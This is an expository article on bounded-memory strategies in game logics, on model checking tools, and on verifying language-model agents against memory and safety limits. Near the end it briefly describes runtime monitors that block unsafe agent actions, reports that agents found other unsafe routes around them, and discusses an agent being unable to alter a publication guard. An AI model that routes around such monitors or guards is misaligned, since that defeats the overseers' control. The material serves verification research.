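If ψ does contain others, we work from the innermost one outwards. By the same argument, each inner formula that was true is still true, though some that were false may have become true. Since ψ has no negation in front of them, this can't make ψ false.

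The second part follows from the first. If a universal formula is false, its negation is true, and moving the negation inwards turns it into an existential formula. The same proof works for memory states, because a larger machine can leave its extra states unused, as Vester points out.

The first part can fail for a formula with a single negation. In the shell game with a wait of three steps, let φ mean that the Guesser can force a correct guess. Then φ is false with a window of three observations and true with a window of four, so ¬φ changes from true to false when the window grows.

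The lemma doesn't cover formulas that are neither existential nor universal. The formula in the voting example is that whatever the voter does, the coercer then has a strategy for carrying out the threat. It nests one kind of coalition operator inside the other. In formulas like this, longer recall could help either side, and the logic gives both sides the same recall bound n.

### When neither side can force the outcome

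Even if the assumed memory bound is correct, showing that an attacker can't force harm doesn't rule harm out. The attacker may have no strategy that works on every play but still succeed on many plays, and the other agents may have no way to prevent it.

Belardinelli and colleagues show this with the shell game too. If the window is too short, the Guesser can't force a correct guess, because she has to point to the same shell wherever the ball is. But the Shuffler can't force a wrong guess either, because he has to hide the ball before she points, and some guess would be right wherever he puts it.

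If the Shuffler chooses among ten shells at random, a Guesser who has forgotten everything still wins 10 per cent of the time. Over 20 games, she has an 88 per cent chance of winning at least once.

In a game where two players take turns and see everything, and the goal is ω-regular, one side can always force the result it wants. This is called *determinacy*. It fails in the shell game because each player has to act without knowing something the other has decided or will decide.

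A safety claim should therefore be about what the defenders can do. The formula $\langle\langle \mathit{defenders}\rangle\rangle G\,\neg\mathit{harm}$ is harder to satisfy than "the attacker can't force harm", but if it is true, it stays true when either side gets more memory.

### Giving the opponent a bound of its own

Sometimes no strategy works against every opponent, and a designer may want to assume that the opponent's memory is limited. The basic ATL formula has no place for this assumption. The logic would need to quantify over the opponent's strategies explicitly, give each side its own bound, and fix the order of the quantifiers. If σ is a machine with n states for the system and τ is a machine with m states for the opponent, there are two possibilities:

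$$\exists\sigma\,\forall\tau:\ \mathrm{play}(\sigma,\tau)\models\varphi \qquad\text{or}\qquad \forall\tau\,\exists\sigma:\ \mathrm{play}(\sigma,\tau)\models\varphi.$$

*Temporal Synthesis for Bounded Systems and Environments*, by Kupferman, Lustig and colleagues, calls the first *strong* and the second *weak* realizability. The paper studies systems that exchange signals with an environment, where both sides have full information. Without bounds, the two versions are equivalent because of determinacy, but with bounds they can differ.

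In one example, the system must always predict the environment's next signal, which is either on or off. An environment with a single state always sends the same signal, so one such environment always sends on and the other always sends off. For each, some system predicts every signal correctly. But no single system does so for both, because it has to make its first prediction before it has received any signal. Only the strong version is useful to a designer who doesn't know which opponent the system will face.

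Kupferman and colleagues generalise this to every bound k by constructing a goal that no system can guarantee against all environments with k states, although no single environment with k states can defeat every system. But if no finite number of early mistakes can spoil the goal, as with predicting correctly from some point on, the system can use the early rounds to learn which environment it faces, so strong and weak realizability coincide.

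If the assumed bound is too low, what the system learns may be wrong. Suppose a tester presses a device's button once a day, and a light either comes on or stays off. If the device is deterministic and has at most m memory states, a light that comes on m days in a row will always come on, because by then the device has either been through all its states or started to repeat itself. A device with m + 1 states can work for m days and fail on the next. A device needs only 366 states, which fit in nine bits, to pass a 365-day test and then fail.

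Bounding the opponent also makes the designer's problem harder to solve. Kupferman and colleagues state the costs for goals given as a deterministic Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads infinite sequences, with the bounds in unary:

| System's memory | Environment's memory | Cost of deciding strong realizability |
|---|---|---|
| no limit | no limit | quadratic time |
| n states | no limit | NP-complete |
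| n states | m states | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| no limit | m states | apparently doubly exponential in m |

When both sides have bounds, the algorithm can't expect to do better than trying every system against every environment.

### How much memory an opponent can use

Once the coalition's strategy is fixed, the game determines how much memory an opponent could use. Suppose the coalition has one member, whose machine has m memory states, and the game has a set S of states. The product of the game and the machine has |S| · m states. An opponent who wants to reach a bad state needs a path to it through the product. The shortest path never visits the same product state twice, so it takes fewer than |S| · m moves.

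The opponent can store this list of moves in a machine with one memory state per move. It therefore needs at most |S| · m memory states, even if it observes nothing after the start. This assumes that the opponent knows the coalition's machine and the starting state, and that no other agents interfere.

If the opponent can observe the whole product, including the coalition's memory state, it needs only one memory state, because it can choose each move from the current product state alone. If it sees the game state but not the coalition's memory, it needs at most m states, because it can track that memory by running a copy of the coalition's machine.

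If the robot has two memory states and the carriage has three positions, the limit is 3 · 2 = 6 memory states. A strategy that keeps the carriage away from a position against every opponent with six memory states also does so against every other opponent. In practice, we can check this by searching the product graph, without listing any opponents.

Similar limits apply to goals about infinite plays. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) notes that an environment of a given size, facing a given system, can produce only input sequences that eventually repeat, and the sizes of the environment and the system limit how long this takes. Kupferman and colleagues cite the result that if some input makes a finite system violate its specification, then so does an input that a finite machine can generate. We can therefore safely assume that the opponent's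 memory is finite, but not that it is smaller than a limit chosen for convenience.

The limit depends on m, so a modeller has to choose the coalition's machine before calculating it. An opponent bound of 100 may be more than enough against a controller with five memory states and too small against one with 5,000. If the controller is a language model with one memory state for every possible context, the limit is too large to be useful.

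### Players who can't count to the last round

Economists have studied opponents with bounded memory since the 1980s, mostly in the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns one point more in that round, whatever the other player does.

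Suppose the players play T rounds and both know T. In the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate. Since both will defect then, neither loses anything by defecting in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in every equilibrium they defect throughout.

The argument assumes that the players can tell when the last round has come. Consider machines that choose their action from their memory state alone and then update that state when they see the other player's action. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two memory states. Against tit-for-tat, a player has eight possible sequences of actions in a game of three rounds:

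| Player's actions | Tit-for-tat's actions | Player's total | Memory states needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C | C C C | 9 | 1 |
| C C D | C C C | 10 | 3 |
| C D C | C C D | 7 | 2 |
| C D D | C C D | 8 | 2 |
| D C C | C D C | 7 | 2 |
| D C D | C D C | 8 | 2 |
| D D C | C D D | 5 | 2 |
| D D D | C D D | 6 | 1 |

Against tit-for-tat, only one sequence of moves earns more than constant cooperation, and a machine needs three memory states to play it. Tit-for-tat keeps cooperating until the end, so the player's machine receives the same input after each round and has to count to three by itself. If both players are limited to two memory states, neither can improve on tit-for-tat, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

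The same is true for any number of rounds T. Defecting before the end and then returning to cooperation loses at least two points, while defecting in the last round gains one. The only profitable change is to cooperate for T − 1 rounds and then defect, which takes T memory states. Tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium if the limit on memory states is between 2 and T − 1. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of course slides on work by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, gives the same result.

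A player who is wrong about an opponent's memory limit loses points. If the opponent in the three-round game has three memory states and plays C C D, tit-for-tat earns 6 points, whereas constant defection would have earned 9.

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that cooperation can survive even when the limits on memory are very large and both players can count the rounds. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact result. Let T be the number of rounds, and limit the number of states in each player's machine. For any whole number j and large enough T, if both limits are between $T^{1/j}$ and $T^j$, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within 1/j of the payoff for full cooperation. In this equilibrium, the players choose their machines at random.

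According to the course slides, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis use up the players' spare memory. Each player starts by sending the other a "business card", a sequence of moves that the other has to remember. They then cooperate, and from time to time they play back a combination of both cards. If either makes a mistake, the other defects from then on. A player who used its memory to count the rounds would have too little left for the cards.

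Only one of the two players needs limited memory for cooperation to be possible. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* proves that cooperation is possible if one player's memory limit grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds and both players have at least as many memory states as there are rounds.

The usual argument for defection applies again when both players have exponentially many memory states. According to the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that constant defection is the only equilibrium of a $T$-round game if both players have at least $2^{T-1}$ states. For 100 rounds, that is about $6 \times 10^{29}$ states, but a player can record which one it is in with 13 bytes. An agent that can write itself a short note has that much memory, so these theorems give little reason to expect that an inability to count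 rounds will make language-model agents cooperate.

The survey also wrongly says that Rubinstein's work is about a game with a known end. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studies a game that never ends, in which each player wants the machine with the highest average payoff and, among those, the one with the fewest states. Full cooperation is then impossible. If both players use tit-for-tat, neither machine ever enters its defecting state, so each player would rather drop that state. But a machine without it always cooperates, and the other player can exploit it. A preference for less memory therefore undermines cooperation in this model, although a limit on memory can help cooperation in another.

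### How much larger an opponent has to be

Neyman also discusses games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In *matching pennies*, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. If the first player has n memory states, she can choose n coin faces at random before the game and repeat that sequence forever.

To predict the first player, the opponent has to store her sequence, which is one of $2^n$ possibilities. A theorem by Ben-Porath, which Neyman reports, shows that if the opponent's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in $n$, the first player can average close to zero in the long run. If it grows exponentially at a high enough rate, the opponent eventually wins almost every round.

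For machines with few states this is a generous safety margin, but it looks smaller when measured in bits. A player with 1,000 memory states has only ten bits of memory, and an opponent needs roughly 1,000 bits (125 bytes) to predict her, which any agent with a file can store.

### When longer memory gives no advantage

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) argues that a longer memory sometimes gives a player no advantage. Suppose player X is *memory-one*, meaning that its probability of cooperating depends only on what both players did in the last round. Then whatever strategy player Y uses, however long its memory, Y could replace it with some memory-one strategy and both players would get the same average payoffs.

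To see why, let $v_s$ be the long-run share of rounds with outcome $s$, which is CC, CD, DC or DD, with X's action first. Let $p_s$ be the probability that X cooperates after $s$, and $q_s$ the share of rounds after $s$ in which Y cooperates. X ignores everything before the last round, so once we know $s$, the older history that Y remembers tells us nothing more about X's next action. The share of rounds in which both cooperate is therefore

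$$v_{CC} = \sum_s v_s\, p_s\, q_s,$$

and similar equations hold for the other outcomes. A memory-one player who cooperates with probability $q_s$ after $s$ satisfies the same equations. If they have only one solution, the average payoffs must be the same.

For example, suppose X plays tit-for-tat and Y repeats the pattern C, C, D, which normally requires counting to three. After the first few rounds, the outcomes repeat in the order DC, CC, CD, with X's move listed first. Y could produce the same sequence without counting by defecting after CC and cooperating after anything else. Y's average payoff is 7/3 either way.

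The result holds only if the players repeat the same game with no known end and care only about their long-run averages. In the three-round game above, an opponent that can count rounds earns 10 points instead of 9 against tit-for-tat, a memory-one player. In an endless game, one extra point wouldn't change the average. For the same reason, the result gives no protection against an opponent that needs to cause harm only once.

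X's strategy must also stay fixed and depend only on the last round. A machine with two memory states may not qualify, because it can record something that happened many rounds ago.

Finally, the right probabilities $q_s$ depend on X, so Y has to know whom it is facing. When a player has several opponents, optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform memory-one strategies, as Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*.

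A player can also choose a strategy that doesn't require a limit on the opponent's memory. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that react only to the opponent's last n moves and are never the first to defect. Against such a player, the opponent maximises its payoff by cooperating fully, even if it remembers more than n rounds. This still assumes the opponent wants to maximise its payoff, which an attacker might not.

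## How large a memory bound can model checkers handle?

In published tests, a model checker handled recall bounds of up to 25 observations in a simple game, but only 5 in a slightly more complicated one. Tools that search for short rule lists or small finite machines have similarly low limits. An AI agent's run can include hundreds of tool calls and fill a million-token context window, so a modeller has to simplify the agent's memory drastically before using these tools.

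### True, false or undefined

Malvone points out that a model checker can't work directly with perfect-recall strategies, because each one specifies actions for infinitely many histories. The three-valued method of Belardinelli and colleagues avoids this problem for some formulas. It raises the recall bound n until the coalition can force its goal ("true") or the other agents can prevent it ("false"). Until then, the answer is "undefined".

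For each n, the program writes two ordinary formulas, one for "true" and one for "false". It gets the second by moving a negation inwards, which turns "eventually" into "always not" and replaces each coalition with the agents outside it. In the shell game, for example, the two formulas are

$$\langle\langle \mathit{Guesser}\rangle\rangle F\,\mathit{correct} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle\langle \mathit{Shuffler}\rangle\rangle G\,\neg\mathit{correct}.$$

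The program then checks both formulas in the enlarged game, whose states are histories.

A "true" or "false" answer also holds under perfect recall. The two answers can't conflict, because if both sides used winning strategies, the resulting play would both satisfy and violate the goal. This works for every ATL* formula, including the voting formula that the preservation lemma doesn't cover. If the coercer decides t steps after seeing the proof of a vote, that formula is undefined for memory bounds up to t and true from t + 1 on.

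The search never ends for matching pennies, because neither player can force a win with any amount of memory. In 2018, before they had a tool, Belardinelli and colleagues described a variant in which the second player sees the first player's coin but has to wait before choosing. The program stops on this variant as soon as the memory bound n is large enough to cover the wait.

### Shells and voters

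Belardinelli and colleagues built this method into MCMAS-BR, an extension of the open-source model checker MCMAS. It accepts ATL formulas but not full ATL*, and gives all agents the same recall bound. It stores sets of histories as binary decision diagrams, which can represent huge sets compactly if the sets are regular enough. The tests ran on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory and had a time limit of one hour.

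With 20 shells and 20 waiting steps, the results for "the Guesser can force a correct guess" were:

| Recall bound | Reachable histories | Possible histories | Seconds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,421 | $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ | 1.5 | undefined |
| 9 | 4,021 | $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ | 15 | undefined |
| 13 | 5,621 | $5.7 \times 10^{40}$ | 67 | undefined |
| 17 | 7,221 | $2.0 \times 10^{53}$ | 97 | undefined |
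| 21 | 8,821 | $6.8 \times 10^{65}$ | 73 | true |
| 25 | 10,421 | $2.3 \times 10^{78}$ | 180 | true |

The result becomes "true" once the window is longer than the wait. The check at bound 21 took less time than the one at 17, probably because the program can stop when it finds a winning strategy but has to rule out all strategies before it returns "undefined". With 30 shells and 24 waiting steps, bound 17 took about nine minutes, and bounds 21 and 25 exceeded the one-hour limit, even though a window of 25 would have let the Guesser win.

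The possible histories include every sequence that the program's encoding can express. With 20 shells and 20 waiting steps, the encoding has 22 values for the Shuffler's state and 62 for the Guesser's, which gives 1,364 pairs and $1{,}364^n$ sequences of length n.

Almost none of these sequences can happen, because the ball stays in its shell and the waiting steps come in a fixed order. With N shells, m waiting steps and a recall bound of n, the number of reachable histories is

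$$1 + N(m+1) + N^2 n.$$

The 1 stands for the empty table. Before the guess, the ball can be in any of N shells at any of m + 1 steps. After the guess, there are $N^2$ combinations of where the ball is and which shell the Guesser chose. The game then stays in its final state, which gradually fills the window, so each combination adds n histories.

The number of reachable histories therefore grows only linearly with n, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that their tool can check systems with over $10^{85}$ possible histories. It can check the game with 30 shells, 20 waiting steps and a bound of 25, which has that many, but only about 23,000 of them can occur. In a game where any state could follow any other, a much smaller bound would produce more than 23,000 reachable histories.

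A game with few reachable histories can still take too long to check if the agents have many strategies. An agent with two actions and 100 histories that it can tell apart has $2^{100}$ strategies. In the voting scenario with two voters and eight waiting steps, checking the coercer's threat took 10 seconds at bound 7, 463 seconds at bound 9 and 3,130 seconds at bound 11, although the game at bound 11 had only 445 reachable histories. With three voters and six waiting steps, it took 1.7 seconds at bound 3, 623 seconds at bound 5 and more than an hour at bound 7.

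Belardinelli and colleagues say that the time grows exponentially with the memory bound. The voting results fit this better than the shell game results, where the time less than tripled between bounds 13 and 25. The shell game's diagrams took only about 72 megabytes at bound 25, if the published figures are in bytes, so computer memory was not the obstacle there.

### Searching for short rules

Other tools limit the length of a strategy's description instead. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) presents the first model checker for natural strategies, the ordered lists of rules described earlier. The checker tries the shortest lists first. For each list, it deletes the moves that the rules exclude and checks whether the goal holds on every remaining play.

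The number of candidate lists affects this tool much more than the number of states does. Its response times stayed about the same even for games with millions of states. Aruta and colleagues advise using at most 10 symbols for a single agent, and fewer for a coalition. The three-rule plan for buying a train ticket already has 10 symbols, and the gold digger's rules have 27.

Rules about the past are harder still. The tool handles them by unrolling the game into a tree of histories that it cuts off at five steps, so it can't examine anything after that.

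"No" answers take the longest, because the tool has to try every list up to the limit. To save time, it can first check whether the coalition could win with a strategy of any size, and stop if it couldn't. This doesn't help if a winning strategy exists but is longer than the limit.

In their 2026 paper on having a language model propose the rules, Aruta and colleagues compare their method with NatSTV, a tool from 2025 that searches without such help:

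| Method | States | Agents in coalition | Size limit | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | ran out of time |
| Language model and checker | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Language model and checker | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| Language model and checker | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 |

The limit of 100 in the last row is only a maximum, which a list of five symbols also satisfies, and all the lists are memoryless. More importantly, the checker can confirm a list that the language model proposes, but if the model finds none, a suitable list may still exist. In 72 of 1,411 test cases, the model found no list although the coalition could have won with some strategy. The method can therefore show that a controller can keep a system safe, but not that an attacker has no short plan for causing harm.

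### Searching for small machines

Tools for POMDPs, where a single agent faces hidden states and chance, can search for controllers with k memory states. According to *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, tools such as PAYNT, which evaluate candidate controllers one at a time, struggle as the required memory grows. The paper's own method, CPLUS, doesn't fix k in advance. It runs a planning program on various histories and puts two histories in the same memory state until it finds a continuation after which the planner chooses different actions. This is the Myhill–Nerode idea again, except that CPLUS can only sample the planner's behaviour.

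A model checker then calculates the probability that the resulting machine stays safe. If the probability is too low, the checker returns a set of unsafe plays, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the planner would have chosen another action.

In the paper's example, a robot on a grid of four by three cells sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The robot has to avoid the bad cells and the edge with probability above 0.7. The first machine has one memory state and always moves right, which usually takes the robot off the grid. When this machine produces an unsafe play, CPLUS builds one with four memory states, which moves right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells. This machine succeeds with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

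CPLUS is certain to finish only if a finite machine can reproduce the planner's behaviour and that behaviour is safe enough. But checking a given machine takes polynomial time in the sizes of the POMDP and the machine, so a tool can check much larger machines than it could find by trying them all. The guarantee applies only to the machine, so an operator who keeps running the original planner doesn't get it.

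Kutay and colleagues tested controllers with 4, 8 or 16 memory states and measured their rewards by simulation. In the "shuttle" benchmark, their eight-state controller earned 32.9, as much as a planner that tracked its exact belief. A controller that used its eight states to store recent observations earned 0. In another benchmark, even a controller with 16 well-chosen states earned only 0.60, compared with 2.08 for the planner.

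Memory states are more useful in some situations than in others. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* reduces computation by varying the number of available memory states with the current state and observation. To choose these numbers, it briefly runs another solver on a sample of the POMDPs and takes the largest number of memory states that the solver used in each situation.

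### What abstraction would have to achieve

If each tool call counts as one step, a recall bound of 25 covers the last 25 calls of a run that may have hundreds. If each token counts as one step, the same bound covers about one sentence, and Kimi K3's context window is about 42,000 times as long. Sixteen memory states hold four bits, while that window holds 18.2 million bits when full. Faster computers won't close this gap, because each additional bit doubles the number of memory states.

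*Abstraction* means replacing a detailed model with a smaller one that keeps only the distinctions relevant to the formula. For example, if the modeller merges the 20 waiting steps of the shell game into one, a recall bound of 2 is enough instead of 21. This is valid as long as nothing in the formula or the game depends on the number of waiting steps.

Another way is to merge memory contents. An agent that has to remember which of two accounts to pay from might need only the labels "A", "B" and "unknown", whatever else its context contains. Let $\alpha(c)$ be the label of context $c$, and let $G$ and $T$ be the agent's output and update functions. The labels can replace the contexts exactly if, for every observation $o$,

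$$\alpha(c)=\alpha(c') \ \Rightarrow\ G(c,o)=G(c',o) \ \text{ and } \ \alpha(T(c,o))=\alpha(T(c',o)).$$

In other words, two contexts with the same label must lead to the same action and the same next label. A language model could easily violate this condition, for instance if an irrelevant sentence in a log file makes it pay from the wrong account. Nobody can test all $10^{5{,}470{,}000}$ contexts, and testing a sample can't prove that the condition holds.

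With a weaker requirement, the modeller can list, for each label, every action and next label that any context with that label might produce. If the goal holds for all listed combinations, it also holds for the real agent. But the list may be so broad that the check fails even though the agent is safe, and someone still has to show that the list is complete.

If an approximate answer is enough, the labels may lose some information. Kutay and colleagues prove a lower bound on what this costs. Suppose that at step t, with probability p, the agent is in one of N equally likely situations that it can't tell apart by its current observation. Each requires a different action, and a wrong action costs at least η. With B bits of memory and discount factor γ, the agent then loses at least

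$$\gamma^t\, \eta\, p \left(1 - \frac{B+1}{\log_2 N}\right)$$

compared with perfect recall, whenever this is positive. With 1,024 accounts and four bits, the last factor is 1/2. The true loss is larger, because 16 memory states can distinguish at most 16 of the 1,024 accounts, so the agent chooses wrongly at least 98 per cent of the time.

Software around the language model can enforce an abstraction. Suppose a coding agent may publish its work only if the tests have passed since the last change and the user has approved this version. Tracking these two yes-or-no facts takes only four memory states, however long the run. If a separate program records both facts and blocks publication unless both are true, a model checker can verify the rule even if it assumes the language model might do anything else at any step. This requires that the agent can't alter the record or publish by another route.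 The check would not show that the agent ever finishes its work, because that depends on how the language model uses the rest of its context.

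## What have tests on language models shown?

Researchers have used a model checker to verify agents built on language models, but these agents chose each action from the current state alone, so they had only one memory state. In other experiments, software cut a reasoning model's memory to a few thousand tokens, and the model solved maths problems about as well as before. Neither result shows how many memory states a language model can use, a number that is hard to measure.

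### A prompt for every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a memoryless strategy in a world with chance events. In state $s$, the agent's action is

$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s))).$$

The encoder $I$ turns the state into a prompt, the language model $f$ replies, and the parser $O$ extracts an action from the reply.

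The tool starts at the initial state, prompts the language model for an action and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state. The tool uses only prompts and replies, so it works with a language model of any size or design.

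One of the tests is Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross a four-by-four grid of ice from one corner to the opposite one without falling into any of four holes. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.33, and otherwise the agent slips sideways. The prompt explains the rules, lists the holes and gives the agent's position. Gross and colleagues tested five small open models and compared them with a neural network that had learned the task by reinforcement learning:

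| Agent | Probability of falling in | States reached | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 15,276 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 | less than 1 |

Mistral's agent never crosses the lake, despite its seemingly perfect score. The shortest route visits seven positions, and this agent reached only four. Its 4 states and 10 transitions fit just one strategy, answering "up" every time. The agent starts in the top row, so it can't move up and only slips back and forth along the edge. The property Storm checked was about falling in, and this strategy satisfies it.

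In a second test, the models controlled a taxi that had to avoid running out of fuel. With three of the five models, the taxi ran out with probability 1, while with the reinforcement-learning baseline it never did. In a simple stock market, Llama 3.2 went bankrupt with probability 0.15 and three other models never did. The check of DeepSeek-R1 did not finish within the five-hour time limit.

Waiting for the language model took up nearly all of this time. DeepSeek-R1 is the smallest of the five, but it reasons at length before answering, and on Frozen Lake it took about 15 minutes per state.

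Storm's results hold only for this combination of model, prompt, parser and random seed. A language model that samples its output is a randomised strategy, and fixing the seed selects one deterministic strategy from it. Suppose a model chooses the right action 95 per cent of the time in each of 14 states, independently. A given seed then has about an even chance of producing a wrong choice in at least one state, and the agent will repeat that mistake whenever it returns to that state. To check the sampling agent itself, Storm would need the probability of each possible token, which the software that ran the models did not supply.

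The lack of memory doesn't explain the poor scores, because an agent that sees the full state needs no memory to achieve these goals. The tests therefore measured how well some small models from 2025 chose actions, but didn't measure how much they could remember.

### Letting the model write the strategy

A year later, in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) avoided the slow queries by having the language model write all the weights of a small neural network. This network, which is not trained, chooses the actions instead of the language model.

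The model can write exact rules in this form because the network's inputs are whole numbers. With $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, two artificial neurons are enough to test whether an input $x$ is at least $c$:

$$\mathrm{relu}(x-c+1) - \mathrm{relu}(x-c) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \ge c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A neuron in the next layer can combine several tests into a rule such as "if x is at least 3 and y is at least 2, go left".

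DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro wrote networks for Frozen Lake, a taxi world and a stock market, the largest of which had 14,551 states. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success before the models received any feedback from Storm. In Frozen Lake, the highest possible probability of crossing is 0.822, so the earlier baseline, which fell in with probability 0.18, was close to the best possible for an agent that tries to cross.

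The comparison with 2025 isn't entirely fair to the older models, because they had to answer a separate question in every state, while the newer ones received the formal description of the world and could plan the whole strategy at once.

Verification was still useful. In one version of the taxi world, the taxi has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first network in one run met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. Gross then showed the model a list of its mistakes. The revised network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of the states, but met the requirement with probability 0. The first network's mistakes were in states that didn't matter for the requirement, but at least one of the revised network's mistakes was in a state that did. With Storm's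 result as feedback, the model repaired the network in one round.

A network that passes a check on one task may fail at a slightly longer one. Six networks could complete two taxi jobs with certainty, which was as far as the original check went. Four of them could also complete three jobs. The other two never did, and they went wrong only after the second job.

### Adding memory

All the strategies in both papers are memoryless, but Storm can also handle strategies with memory. According to the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), some goals, such as reaching a target before a running total exceeds a limit, require strategies that depend on the past, and Storm typically represents these strategies as finite-state machines. The harder part is getting such a machine from a language model.

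One could extend Gross and colleagues' method by treating the memory as part of the environment, as in the construction with a private variable. Each prompt would contain the current state and a note, and each reply would contain an action and a new note. The tool would then explore pairs of a state and a note, of which Frozen Lake would have at most 170 if ten notes were permitted.

If the notes were free text, the model might word them differently after every history. A step on the ice has up to three outcomes, so there are up to $3^{10}$ = 59,049 histories of ten steps, and each might need its own query. That many queries would take about 12 hours at Llama 3.2's speed and 1.7 years at DeepSeek-R1's. To keep the check feasible, the designer would have to provide a short list of permitted notes or prove that differently worded notes have the same effect.

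Chattopadhayay and Halder give the language model no memory of its own. Their Belief-State Engine calculates the probability of each hidden state from all the observations so far, and the model receives only these probabilities. In the example of the machine part that may be faulty, the test results "sound, sound, faulty" and "faulty, sound, sound" lead to the same belief. A language model that read the results directly might react differently to the two lists, but the engine gives it the same input in both cases.

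Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the agent is then a memoryless strategy on beliefs. By classical theory, the best such strategy is as good as any that uses the full history, but the language model may still choose a bad one. The proof requires that the model not receive the raw history, and the engine needs a correct description of how the world works. In tests on two tasks, agents with the engine earned higher rewards and made more consistent decisions.

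Most work on verifying language-model agents has taken other approaches. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. Only one of them relied on probabilistic models, though the review does not include Gross and colleagues' 2025 paper. None of the 38 demonstrated model checking on realistic long tasks, where a plan may have hundreds of actions.

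Some of the tools in the review check a fixed workflow before the agent starts. One of these, AgentProof, checks workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it can't check plans that the agent makes while running. Another tool uses a language model to check a robot's plan through a sliding window, and worked best with a window of five actions. This checker also has bounded recall, so it could miss a mistake that depends on something before the window.

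The most mature tools monitor the agent while it runs and block unsafe actions. In one study, monitors blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes. Another monitor, Agent-C, makes the model replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the model also completed slightly more of its work. Dantas and colleagues consider the evidence for most of the field's main claims very weak, because each claim rests on one or two studies.

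### Machines built from records of agents

Another approach is to build a finite machine from records of what an agent does. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, did this for 12 public collections of agent runs. They reduced each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and built a machine with an initial state and one state for each activity, so the machine's current state is the latest activity.

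Suppose the recorded activities are "user, search, edit, search, execute". The machine has a single state for "search", and either "edit" or "execute" can follow it. The agent executed only after it had edited something, but the machine can't represent this because it doesn't record whether an edit has happened.

The 12 machines have between 7 and 43 states. These counts depend on how many labels the researchers use for the messages and on the algorithm, so they don't show that the agents have at most 43 memory states. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues get 25 states, while an older algorithm, RPNI, had 59,510 when it reached its time limit.

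They also measured how much the past helps to predict the next activity, which is more informative. The following averages cover five of the collections, and the last column translates the remaining uncertainty into a number of equally likely options:

| Information used for the prediction | Uncertainty in bits | Equivalent options |
|---|---|---|
| How common each activity is | 2.44 | 5.4 |
| The latest activity | 0.93 | 1.9 |
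| The last seven activities | 0.75 | 1.7 |

The latest activity accounts for most of the improvement, but the earlier ones help too. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents remember more than one step. The label "execute" could stand for a test that passed or one that failed. A memoryless agent would see the result and react to it, and the earlier activities may only help the researcher guess what it was. The records also contain messages from users and tools, which may have memories of their own.

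The measurement could also miss memory the agent has. If an instruction from 100 steps ago affects one action in a thousand, it hardly changes the average.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses Alergia, an algorithm that can discover hidden states. A language model first sorts the agent's actions and observations into categories. Alergia then arranges all the runs in a tree and merges two points if what follows them is statistically similar, which is a version of the Myhill–Nerode idea. So two searches can remain separate states if the agent usually edits after one and executes after the other.

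These states still describe the agent and its surroundings together. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also built each machine from only 20 runs, and a behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 runs.

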